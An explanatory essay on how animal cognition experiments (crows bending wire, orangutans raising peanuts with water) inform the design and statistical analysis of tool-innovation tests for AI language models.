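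To test for functional fixedness, the tester can say in half the stories that Mia has just finished drinking her milk from the mug. The mug is empty in both versions, so it would dig equally well. Going by the results with Bobo's box, the added detail should make children less likely to choose the mug for digging, with a larger effect at age seven than at age five.

If both the children and the model choose the mug nearly every time, the item is too easy to show a difference between them. The tester can then remove the list and tell them that Mia has only a flat sheet of stiff card and some string. They now have to think of folding the card into a scoop, so the item tests whether they can make a tool. If the results of the hook task carry over, many of the five-year-olds who chose the mug won't think of folding the card.

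## Comparing models with animals

Some researchers want to compare models with animals as well as with children, because an animal that makes a new tool shows that the problem can be solved without language or instruction. A model that suggests folding a card into a scoop may be repeating a craft book, and a five-year-old may have got the idea from a parent, but a crow that makes a hook has not had hooks explained to it.

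An animal can solve a problem without causal insight, which here means working out what an action will do before trying it. It may have inherited the necessary movements, an experimenter may have trained it on similar problems, or it may have tried one thing after another until something worked. Biologists have developed controls to distinguish these explanations from causal insight.

### A crow that bent wire

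The hook task that psychologists give to children began with Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes an experiment in which Betty and a male crow chose between a hooked and a straight wire to lift a small bucket of meat out of a vertical pipe. When the male took the hooked wire away on the fifth trial, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and got the food.

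The researchers then gave the two birds only straight wire. The birds made ten attempts, not counting seven trials in which a bird dropped the wire down the tube. Betty bent the wire and got the food in nine, and the male got it once with a straight wire. Betty usually tried the straight wire first. Then she wedged one end in some sticky tape, or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She had used ready-made hooks before, but her only experience of bendable material in the laboratory was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Before that she had lived in the wild, and nobody had recorded her behavior there.

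Fourteen years later, *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) partly filled that gap. The researchers watched 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from twigs. The crows cut the hook from the joint where the twig had met the stem, but ten also bent the shaft. Most held the twig underfoot and pulled it with the bill. One wedged twigs upright in holes and pulled them sideways, much as Betty had done with the tape. A twig springs back, so a crow has to bend it well past the final shape. The same force applied to wire produces a pronounced bend, so Betty may have been following a routine that her species uses on twigs.

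Rutz and colleagues don't rule out that the crow understood what she was doing, and there is some evidence that she did more than repeat a habit. Weir and Kacelnik (2006), in *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools*, gave her aluminium strips, some of which she had to straighten. She modified the strip correctly on four of the five trials that required straightening, which a bird that always bends its tools would have failed. However, wild crows also adjust the curve of their tools as they work, so this flexibility may be part of the habit.

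The original experiment did not include a task that the crow, Betty, could do with straight wire, a simple control that Rutz and colleagues recommend. If Betty had bent the wire in that task too, her hooks would have been poor evidence that she was responding to the problem.

### Rooks and the argument over insight

Rooks belong to the crow family, but researchers have not seen them use tools to find food in the wild. In 2009, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery published experiments with hand-raised rooks, so their history was much better known than Betty's. The rooks first learned to drop a stone down a tube to tip a platform with a worm on it. According to *Smart Rooks Use Tools*, a summary in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, the rooks then picked stones of the right size without training, and immediately used a stick when they had one instead of a stone. When they needed one tool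 to reach another, every bird succeeded on the first trial. They also bent wire into hooks to lift a bucket.

In a University of Cambridge announcement, Emery called this "the first unambiguous evidence of animal insight" because the rooks made a hook on their first trial and had never made one from wire before. They had already used a ready-made hook, though, so they had seen which shape worked. The wire didn't always need bending either. A figure caption reproduced in MindBlog's *Tool use and the evolution of intelligence* (2009) describes working hooks from all four rooks, but also two trials in which a bird stabbed the bucket with straight wire.

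Johan Lind and colleagues suggested that the rooks' abilities came from shaping, in which an animal is rewarded for successive steps towards a behaviour. In a reply quoted in MindBlog's *Insightful problem solving in birds* (2009), Bird and Emery agreed that shaping explained how the rooks learned to drop stones. But shaping requires at least one reward for the behaviour itself, and the rooks first bent wire without ever having been rewarded for it.

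This is a good answer to the claim that the rooks' behavior was shaped, in the strict sense, but a weaker answer to the idea that they combined things they had learned separately. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* (2020) quotes researchers who worked with rooks as accepting that an animal may seem insightful because it chains together actions that have earned rewards, or applies a solution from another task. Inheritance also remains possible, since rooks build nests from twigs and may yank and twist them as they do so.

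Some of the disagreement is about the word "insight". *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024) collects conflicting definitions from animal research. In one, the animal imagines possible solutions before it acts. In another, it spontaneously connects existing behaviours. Chained behaviours would count as insight under the second definition, but under the first they are the rival explanation. A sudden solution is also weak evidence of insight. The crows in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (2016) spontaneously started dropping stones but did not attend to how heavy the objects were, although weight can determine whether a dropped object works. Saying which explanation an experiment excludes is more useful than asking whether the animal had insight.

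### Raising a peanut with water

Mendes, Hanus and Call (2007), in *Raising the level*, gave five orangutans at Leipzig Zoo a clear vertical tube with a peanut floating in a little water, out of reach. On the first trial, all five collected water in their mouths from a drinking device and spat it into the tube until they could reach the peanut, using about three mouthfuls each. Because one mouthful is rarely enough, an ape is unlikely to get the peanut through a single lucky action.

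Other apes found it much harder. *Comparing the Performances of Apes* (Hanus, Mendes and colleagues, 2011) reports that none of the 19 chimpanzees and five gorillas tested at the same zoo put any water in the tube. At two sanctuaries, five of 24 chimpanzees and none of ten orangutans succeeded.

The researchers also checked whether the chimpanzees were spitting out of frustration or because there was a tube to spit into. They tested ten chimpanzees that could do the task, six of which had learned it by watching others. The chimpanzees spat about seven times more often when the peanut lay at the bottom of the tube than when it was stuck within reach at the top or lay on a table too far away for water to help.

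The Leipzig chimpanzees may have failed because they were too familiar with their drinking device. After the researchers installed a second device that looked different, five of 19 chimpanzees spat water into the tube, always from the new device, and two got the peanut. Hanus and colleagues suggest that functional fixedness was the cause, since the old device had always been for drinking. Across both sites, chimpanzees that had a new device from the start spat significantly more often than those that had only the old one. They also had a higher success rate, but that difference could have been due to chance.

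An ape might get a peanut out of a clear tube without insight if it happened to spit into the tube, saw the peanut rise, and repeated whatever brought it closer. Ebel, Schmelz and colleagues (2019), in *Innovative problem solving in great apes*, therefore used an opaque tube with a hole near the top, so that the peanut stayed hidden until it had almost reached the top. None of 24 chimpanzees new to the task spat into the tube in the first two sessions. The researchers then showed them a tube already full of water, with the peanut floating at the top, before giving them a dry one. Three chimpanzees then added water, and one continued until she got the peanut.

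Visible progress mattered less to apes that already knew the solution. Of ten that had just solved the clear tube again, seven also solved the opaque one. Ebel and colleagues then gave these seven a tube that leaked. The five chimpanzees among them had needed a median of 4 mouthfuls of water to solve the opaque tube without a leak. They tried a median of 10 mouthfuls when the leak was hidden at the back and 24 when it was visible at the front. An ape that understood the leak should have given up sooner when it could see the water running out. Five animals are too few to be sure of the difference, and the running water may have kept them interested, but the result is hard to reconcile with a full understanding of why the peanut rises.

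The best evidence that an ape can anticipate the effect comes from a single orangutan. *Raising the level* (Sebastián-Enesco, Amezcua-Valmala and colleagues, 2021) describes how Dahi, at Madrid Zoo, got the peanut out of the opaque tube on his first trial, having never seen the task before. He pulled and bit at the tube, then spat in four mouthfuls of water, although the first three produced no change he could see. The trial took 24 minutes, nearly 16 of them after the first mouthful, whereas later trials averaged less than three minutes.

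That rules out learning from visible progress, but not quite luck. Suppose some apes spit into tubes for other reasons and have an even chance of giving up after each mouthful. One in eight of them, or (1/2)³, would reach a fourth mouthful. The only other orangutan to complete the experiment added no water until he saw the peanut floating in a clear tube. Researchers would need to test many more inexperienced orangutans to find out whether Dahi was exceptional, lucky or typical.

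### Cockatoos and changed problems

Goffin's cockatoos are parrots that nest in existing tree holes, so they have no need to bend twigs. Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017), in *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, chose them because inherited routines seemed an unlikely explanation for anything they did with wire. In more than 1,800 recordings of the birds foraging in their original habitat, the team had found no habitual tool use. (Betty's case is a reason for caution, since nobody had seen wild crows bending twigs when she made her hooks.)

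Laumer and colleagues gave 13 captive cockatoos a pipe cleaner, a piece of string and a bucket in a vertical tube. None succeeded on the first trial. Three eventually made working hooks, two of them after experience with ready-made ones. The third, Moneypenny, made her first hook in the ninth session without such experience. Even she had watched a person wrap a pipe cleaner round a pen to show that the wire keeps its shape and the string does not.

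When the tube was horizontal and the pipe cleaner was already bent, four birds worked out that they had to straighten it. One bird, Fini, learned both tasks, so she hadn't just learned to bend any wire she found. Inherited routines are a less likely explanation for the cockatoos' behavior than for the rooks', and trial and error is a more likely one. Although Moneypenny took a long time to make her hook, it still counts as tool innovation because the tool was new to her.

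Changing a problem after an animal has solved it helps show what the animal has learned. In *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, orangutans made steeper hooks when the basket was fastened down. In *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013) gave ten cockatoos a box of food behind five interlocking devices. One bird opened them all without help, and five more did so after a demonstration or a gradual introduction to the locks. The researchers then reordered the locks or disabled some of them, and in most of these tests the birds adjusted instead of repeating the whole sequence.

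Past experience can also mislead. Bobrowicz, O'Hara and colleagues (2021), in *Goffin's Cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) Can Solve a Novel Problem*, found that skilled tool users could draw on a relevant memory to solve a new problem even when they also had a misleading one. A model faces a similar problem when it has to choose the teapot over the ruler, which is the more obvious association.

### The case for using these methods on AI

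Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that researchers who give psychological tests to AI systems face a problem that animal researchers have dealt with for over a century. The tests were made for people, and a system that works very differently may pass or fail them for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

Animals sometimes fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Dogs did badly when an experimenter moved a reward inside a container and left it behind a screen, so early studies concluded that dogs can't keep track of an object once it is out of sight. Later work showed that the container was distracting them. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with language models that get large sums wrong. A model receives a number in chunks rather than digit by digit, and a common number such as 100 may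 be a single chunk. Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

It is just as easy to overestimate an animal or a machine. Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. The essay compares him to a modern program that names objects in photographs as well as people do, but fails when someone alters the picture in ways no person would notice. The program had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

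Guarding against one risk can increase the other. If a tester rewords a tool problem because the model seems to have misunderstood it, the new wording may give the answer away, as the horse's owner did. The short essay argues for a method and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't establish how often either error occurs with AI. Its advice is useful even to someone who doubts that models think, because the controls can test explanations of behaviour whether or not thinking produces it.

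### Translating the controls

Each control from the animal experiments has an approximate counterpart for models.

| Control | With animals | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Known history | Rooks raised by hand | Training data that researchers can search |
| First-trial success | An orangutan's first session with the tube | The first answer in a new conversation, without feedback |
| Changed apparatus | A bent wire that the bird has to straighten | A simulation with altered physics |
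| Unusual action not needed | A peanut within reach at the top of the tube | The compass appears on the list with the teapot |
| No visible progress | An opaque tube | A simulator that reports nothing until the solver reaches the goal |
| Possible actions | Movements the animal already makes | Moves the model has carried out in simpler tasks |

Training data is the hardest factor to control. The peanut problem resembles Aesop's fable of the thirsty crow that drops stones into a pitcher to raise the water, and a large model's training data almost certainly includes many versions of it. The equivalent of a hand-raised rook would be a small model trained from scratch on text without that story or anything like it. If this model still proposed adding water, it would not be retelling the fable, but if it failed, the cause might only be its small size.

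Training also takes the place of both inheritance and upbringing for a language model. Biologists can ask whether a crow bends wire because of its genes or because of something it learned, but that distinction doesn't apply to a model, because all the abilities it has before the first question come from training.

First trials are easier to arrange for models than for animals. Dahi could encounter the opaque tube for the first time only once, whereas a tester can present it to a model as a new problem in a hundred separate conversations, provided that the tester switches off any feature that carries information between them. The tester should count every first answer, because choosing the best of a hundred would reintroduce trial and error.

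For altered physics, the tester can build the tube in a simulator and put in a reward that sinks. Pouring water no longer helps, but a long hook does. A model that goes on pouring has learned an action, or a story, without the conditions under which it works. The leaking tube is easy to copy as well, and the tester can count how much water the model adds after the leak becomes visible. (The next section covers pairs of written questions that differ in one property.)

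Researchers can easily put the compass back on the list. A solver trying to draw a good circle should then choose it. If a model still picks the teapot, it may have learned that such puzzles have odd answers, and its earlier choice of the teapot is weaker evidence that it reasoned about shape.

Finally, a test has to allow for what the solver can physically do, as the models' trouble with steering in Animal-AI showed. Before giving a model the tube, a tester could check that it can carry water from the same dispenser to an open bowl. Scoring the idea separately from the execution also helps. In the study by Hanus and colleagues, 11 apes spat water into the tube but only five spat enough, so counting peanuts alone would have missed six apes that had at least begun the right action.

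### What cannot be matched

Even apes and children tested with the same tube are hard to compare, because the test conditions differed. Hanus and colleagues gave the task to 72 children, and 8% of four-year-olds, 42% of six-year-olds and 58% of eight-year-olds got the peanut. The children could pour all the water at once from a jug, while the apes had to carry it in their mouths over several trips. The apes also had several trials, while the children had one. Hanus and colleagues therefore treat the apes' results as a minimum estimate of what apes can do.

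A model without a body is even harder to compare with an animal. Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues suggest that orangutans may be inclined towards solutions that use the mouth, because infants cling to their mothers with their hands and explore with their mouths. A model in a simulator has only the actions a programmer gives it. Including "spit water into the tube" gives away most of the solution, but without some way to carry water the problem is impossible. The programmer can provide general movements instead, but then the model has to control them well enough to solve the problem.

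Animals and models also differ in motivation. An animal can fail a test because it lacks motivation, for example because it doesn't care about a peanut. A third orangutan at Madrid dropped out because he wasn't interested, and Weir and colleagues tested Betty alongside the male because crows take less part in experiments when they are separated. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz include simple food-finding tasks in their simulated environment to check that an agent pursues the reward before it attempts harder tasks. This check makes sense for an agent that learns from rewards, but a language model gets its goal only from the prompt and will usually attempt an answer with or without a reward.

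Apes and crows can't read, so they can't take the same written test as a model. Replacing the text with real objects changes the problem, because a sentence that mentions a peanut, a tube and a water dispenser already singles out the dispenser from everything else in the room. Noticing the dispenser may be the hardest part for an ape. Hanus and colleagues were careful about this even with children, having each child water some plants with the jug beforehand to show that using it was allowed without presenting it as a tool for the task. Pictures would leave more of the noticing to the model, but the tester would still have to state the goal in words. An animal has to learn what the tester wants by earning rewards, which adds to the experience that the tester is trying to limit.

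"The level of a chimpanzee" is therefore no better a score for a model than "the tool innovation of a five-year-old", especially since chimpanzees' results varied so much between sites. Even when a model and an animal succeed at the same versions of a task, they may have learned different things. If a simulated agent solves a clear tube and then an opaque one, it has matched seven apes in the experiment by Ebel and colleagues. The tester would still have to find out whether the agent had learned that water raises the peanut or only that pouring is followed by a reward.

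## Ruling out other explanations and analysing the scores

Written tests leave a similar doubt about what a solver has learned. A model that picks the teapot to draw a circle may have chosen it for the shape of its base, but it may also have trained on the question, recalled a household tip or guessed. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, because a model that misreads a photograph or the instructions may still be able to work out how to trace a circle. Testers can check for most of these explanations, some when writing the test and others when analysing the scores.

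### Published items in the training data

Gjerde and colleagues printed all 20 of their questions, with the answers, at the end of their paper. If that paper is collected from the web as training data, a model may learn from it that a wig can sweep a floor. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting such contamination, lists four things the training data may contain, namely the question itself, a reworded version, the document behind the question, or a later discussion of the test. The last is easy to overlook, since even a blog post about the test reveals one of the answers if it mentions the swimming cap.

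One check for memorisation is to search the web for each test item. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched for each question together with its answer, then had a language model judge whether any page contained the item in exact or nearly exact form. They found matches for 47% of the items they sampled from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, ten models averaged 85% on the items that were online and 75% on the rest. Memorisation may explain the gap, but the questions that people copy onto study sites may also be easier. On eight of the 12 tests they audited, though, the models did somewhat worse on the online items.

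The automatic search agreed with human annotators on only 71% of items, mainly because it missed pages that people had found with ordinary search engines. Searching by hand is worthwhile for a test of 20 items.

Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to a text to look for signs that it was trained on that text. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of these methods in 335 evaluations, of which 201 gave the right answer. The most successful method on small datasets needs a set of similar texts the model has never seen, and the researchers ran its final test on at least 1,000 texts. A typical tool innovation test is far too small for that. The researchers conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence, but testers seldom have them for commercial models.

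It is therefore safer to write new items and keep most of them private. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published 112 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that people find easy, and kept the rest private. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can reveal contamination. However, whenever a tester sends a private question to a commercial model, the company receives a copy, so the tester should check whether the company's terms allow it to train on what customers send.

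### Uses that are already common advice

The answer to a new question may already be published, as with the coin trick. Balepur and colleagues were looking for memorised questions, so they deliberately ignored pages that contained only the knowledge behind an answer. Someone testing tool innovation needs to find those pages.

This requires a second search, for the use instead of the question. For the missing rolling pin problem, the tester can search for "roll dough with a bottle" and several other wordings, including in videos. The tester then rates the use 0 if nothing turns up, 1 if a few people mention it and 2 if it is common advice. Two people should search separately and note the date. The tester then reports a separate score for each rating.

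Gjerde and colleagues' items would probably get mixed ratings. Many people must have mentioned using a shoelace as a bookmark or a coin in place of a missing chess king, but few can have written about carrying water in a swimming cap. The researchers acknowledge that complete novelty is hard to ensure, and that models' training data probably includes the general pattern of putting familiar objects to odd uses.

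Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of the items rated 2 and 65% of those rated 0. If there are equal numbers of each, its average is 80%, but only the 65% is good evidence about innovation. People should answer the same items, because if their scores also fall by 30 points, the items rated 0 are just harder.

### Changing one property

Researchers can expose a remembered answer, even when a search has found nothing, by changing a causal property so that the right answer changes. Jiang and colleagues made this kind of change in their guessing game.

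Small changes to a task can have large effects on a model's performance. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a test of whether GPT-4 could work out what a character in a story believes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object in the story was on a box instead of in it.

For the compass item, the options could be a teapot, a vase and a rectangular eraser, with the eraser as the associated object. In one version, the teapot is round and the vase is square, and in the other the shapes are swapped. Each object should have no lid and the same shape at the top as at the base, since someone could trace a round rim or lid instead of the base. The solver gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. The table shows the scores that different ways of choosing would get.

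| How the solver chooses | Single questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| By shape | 100% | 100% |
| Always the teapot | 50% | 0% |
| At random between the teapot and the vase | 50% | 25% |
| At random among all three | 33% | 11% |
| Always the eraser | 0% | 0% |

Mentioning the shape weakens this method because it hints that shape matters. The tester can disguise the hint by also giving each object's colour, weight and material, and keeping these the same in both versions. Adding a pair in which only the teapot's colour changes also helps. The answer should stay the same, so a solver that changes it is probably being inconsistent.

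### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when tested (its performance). Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys as if they didn't know this, but that may be only because they can't yet control their hands well.

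Some differences remain after researchers make such allowances. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. That failure is better evidence of a real difference than a failure to speak would have been.

Firestone recommends giving people the same restrictions as machines. Image-recognition programs sometimes labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These errors seemed less bizarre after researchers made people choose from a list of labels too, and the people picked the program's label more often than chance would predict. In an object-choice test, a model that would otherwise answer "none of these" may also make choices that seem bizarre if it has to pick from a list, so people should have to pick from the same list.

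The wording of a question can also hide a model's ability. Lin describes a test in which GPT-4 had to say whether a character who made a tactless remark knew that it would hurt. GPT-4 did badly when the researchers asked directly but well when they asked whether the character more likely knew or did not know, so its failure was misleading and apparently came from avoiding a definite answer. LLaMA2-70B's success on the original test was also misleading, because it attributed ignorance to the character even in stories that implied knowledge.

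To find out why a model fails a tool item, a tester can ask about each step separately, using a new conversation for each question so that one question doesn't give away the answer to the next.

| Question | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|
| "What are the objects in this picture?" | The model has trouble with perception. |
| "Which would you use to draw a circle?", with a compass on the list | It has misunderstood the task or the format. |
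| "Which of these objects has a rigid, round base?" | It doesn't know the object's properties. |
| "What must an object be like if you want to trace a circle round it?" | It doesn't know what the job requires. |
| "Which would you use to draw a circle?", without the compass | If every other answer was right, it has failed to connect the object with the job. |

Only the failure in the last row is clearly a failure of tool innovation. The tester can report the number of items where the model got the first four questions right, and its score on those items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop from 75.3% with names to 47.3% with pictures needs this kind of breakdown.

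### Option order and repeated runs

A model's answer may change from one run to the next, or with the order of the options. People are sensitive to order too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the answers to a survey question about following politics reduced the share of people choosing one of them by 4.4 percentage points. The share fell by 10.6 points for one model and hardly changed for three others.

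Humanity's First Exam measures how much such inconsistency matters in current models. It has 136 groups of questions, and each group contains an original and three close variants. The subjects include counting objects, following instructions and simple physical reasoning. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times. They used the results to calculate how often a model would answer a question correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

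The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the stricter measure, at 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, which came ninth, fell from 93.4% to 73.7%.

If errors struck at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right with probability

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

The top models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions that it failed only sometimes. A tester can't distinguish these two kinds of failure from a single run.

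Perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, often because a model had misjudged a position or miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for whole groups rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. Altered-property pairs are designed to detect this kind of mistake.

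These scores probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People have no equivalent score, because they answered each original question only once, with 90.8% accuracy, and never saw the variants. To compare the consistency of models and people, a tester has to ask people repeated questions too.

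Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model gets at least one of the 16 answers right, which was close to 100% for every model. Testers should avoid this measure in an object-choice test because someone guessing among three objects would be right at least once in four tries about 80% of the time, and at least once in 16 tries more than 99% of the time.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes runs more alike, but it does not reduce the effect of wording, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out. The tutorial recommends six to ten wordings of a prompt. Researchers should also record refusals separately from wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time in Humanity's First Exam, and this alone lowered its score for whole groups from 67.4% to 63.0%.

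### Correcting for guessing

Scores from tests with different numbers of options need a correction for guessing before anyone compares them. Suppose that a solver knows the answer to a share c of the items and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its expected score p is

p = c + (1 − c)/k

Solving for c gives the usual correction:

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score at chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. People scored 88.2% with four options, which becomes (0.882 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.84. The table shows the rescaled scores from the second experiment by Gjerde and colleagues, without chain-of-thought prompting.

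| | Four options | Corrected | Nine options | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 0.84 | 79.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 0.75 | 71.0% | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 0.67 | 65.3% | 0.61 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 0.35 | 32.3% | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 0.29 | 35.3% | 0.27 |

People and GPT-4o still do worse with nine options after the correction, so the longer list made the task harder for them. The gap between the two stays at about 0.09. GPT-3.5's raw score fell by 11.4 points, more than people's did, but its corrected score barely changed, so it may just have made fewer lucky guesses.

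That conclusion depends on GPT-3.5 having guessed evenly among the options, which is doubtful, since it often chose the associated object. A solver that picks the peeler whenever it can't work out the answer gets no items right by luck, so the correction would make its score too low. The correction can even produce a negative score. The 8.9% that text-davinci-003 scored with three options becomes −0.37, which is impossible for a share of items solved. Testers should publish the raw scores too.

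### Why extra runs can't replace extra items

To compare GPT-4o with people, Gjerde and colleagues averaged its answers to the 20 items in each run and treated each run as a participant. They note that this is "not strictly accurate", because all the runs come from the same model. Lin compares repeated runs of one model to one person reading 40 sentences, which produces 40 observations from only one participant.

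The choice greatly affects the margin of error. GPT-4o's four-option score of 81.3% came from 15 runs with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If we treat the runs as participants, the standard error is 4.0/√15, or about 1 point. It measures how much the score would vary if someone ran the same 20 items again.

Readers usually want to know how well the model would do on other items of the same kind. Suppose that each item is all-or-nothing, so that the model gets it right on every run or on none. Several items in the first experiment came close to this, such as the wig and the swimming cap. A thousand runs would then give the same result as one, and the standard error across items would be

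√(0.81 × 0.19 / 20) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 points. A 95% margin of error would be roughly 17 points either way. To reduce the standard error to 3 points, the tester would need about 170 items.

A model rarely passes every run of a real item or fails every run, so the tester should average each item's scores over its runs. The standard error is the standard deviation of those averages divided by the square root of the number of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. On two popular tests, standard errors that allowed for related questions could be over three times as large as those that didn't.

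If people and a model answer the same items, the tester can compare their scores item by item, which removes some of the variation due to difficulty. Gjerde and colleagues reported a statistically significant gap of 6.9 points between people and GPT-4o. If the gap varied from item to item with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), its standard error over 20 items would be 25/√20, or 5.6 points, and a different set of 20 items could easily have shown no gap.

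None of this supports a claim about AI models in general, which would require testing several models and treating each one as a single case, however many times the tester ran it.

### A checklist for published claims

In their first experiment, Gjerde and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched people when given chain-of-thought prompts. The right-hand column shows how the checklist applies to this finding.

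| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| Which model, settings and prompt does the claim cover? | GPT-4o at temperature 1, with an instruction to evaluate each object. It doesn't cover later models. |
| Could the model have trained on the items? | Probably not, since the researchers wrote them for the study. Newer models may have. |
| Did anyone search for the uses? | The paper describes no search, and some of the uses are probably well known. |
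| Did anyone try the objects? | The paper describes no physical trials, so a "wrong" object might work. |
| Does the right answer change when a causal property changes? | The test had no such pairs. |
| Can a reader tell why the model failed? | Partly. The model explained its choices, but the test had no separate questions about properties or instructions. |
| Did the options change order, and how consistent were the answers? | The order was random. The paper gives average accuracy for each item over ten runs. |
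| How does the score compare with guessing? | The corrected scores are 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for people. |
| How large is the error across items? | Up to about 8 points for GPT-4o, so the close scores don't establish that it was equally good. |
| Did people take the same test? | Yes, but they saw all 20 items in a row, while the model saw each one separately. |
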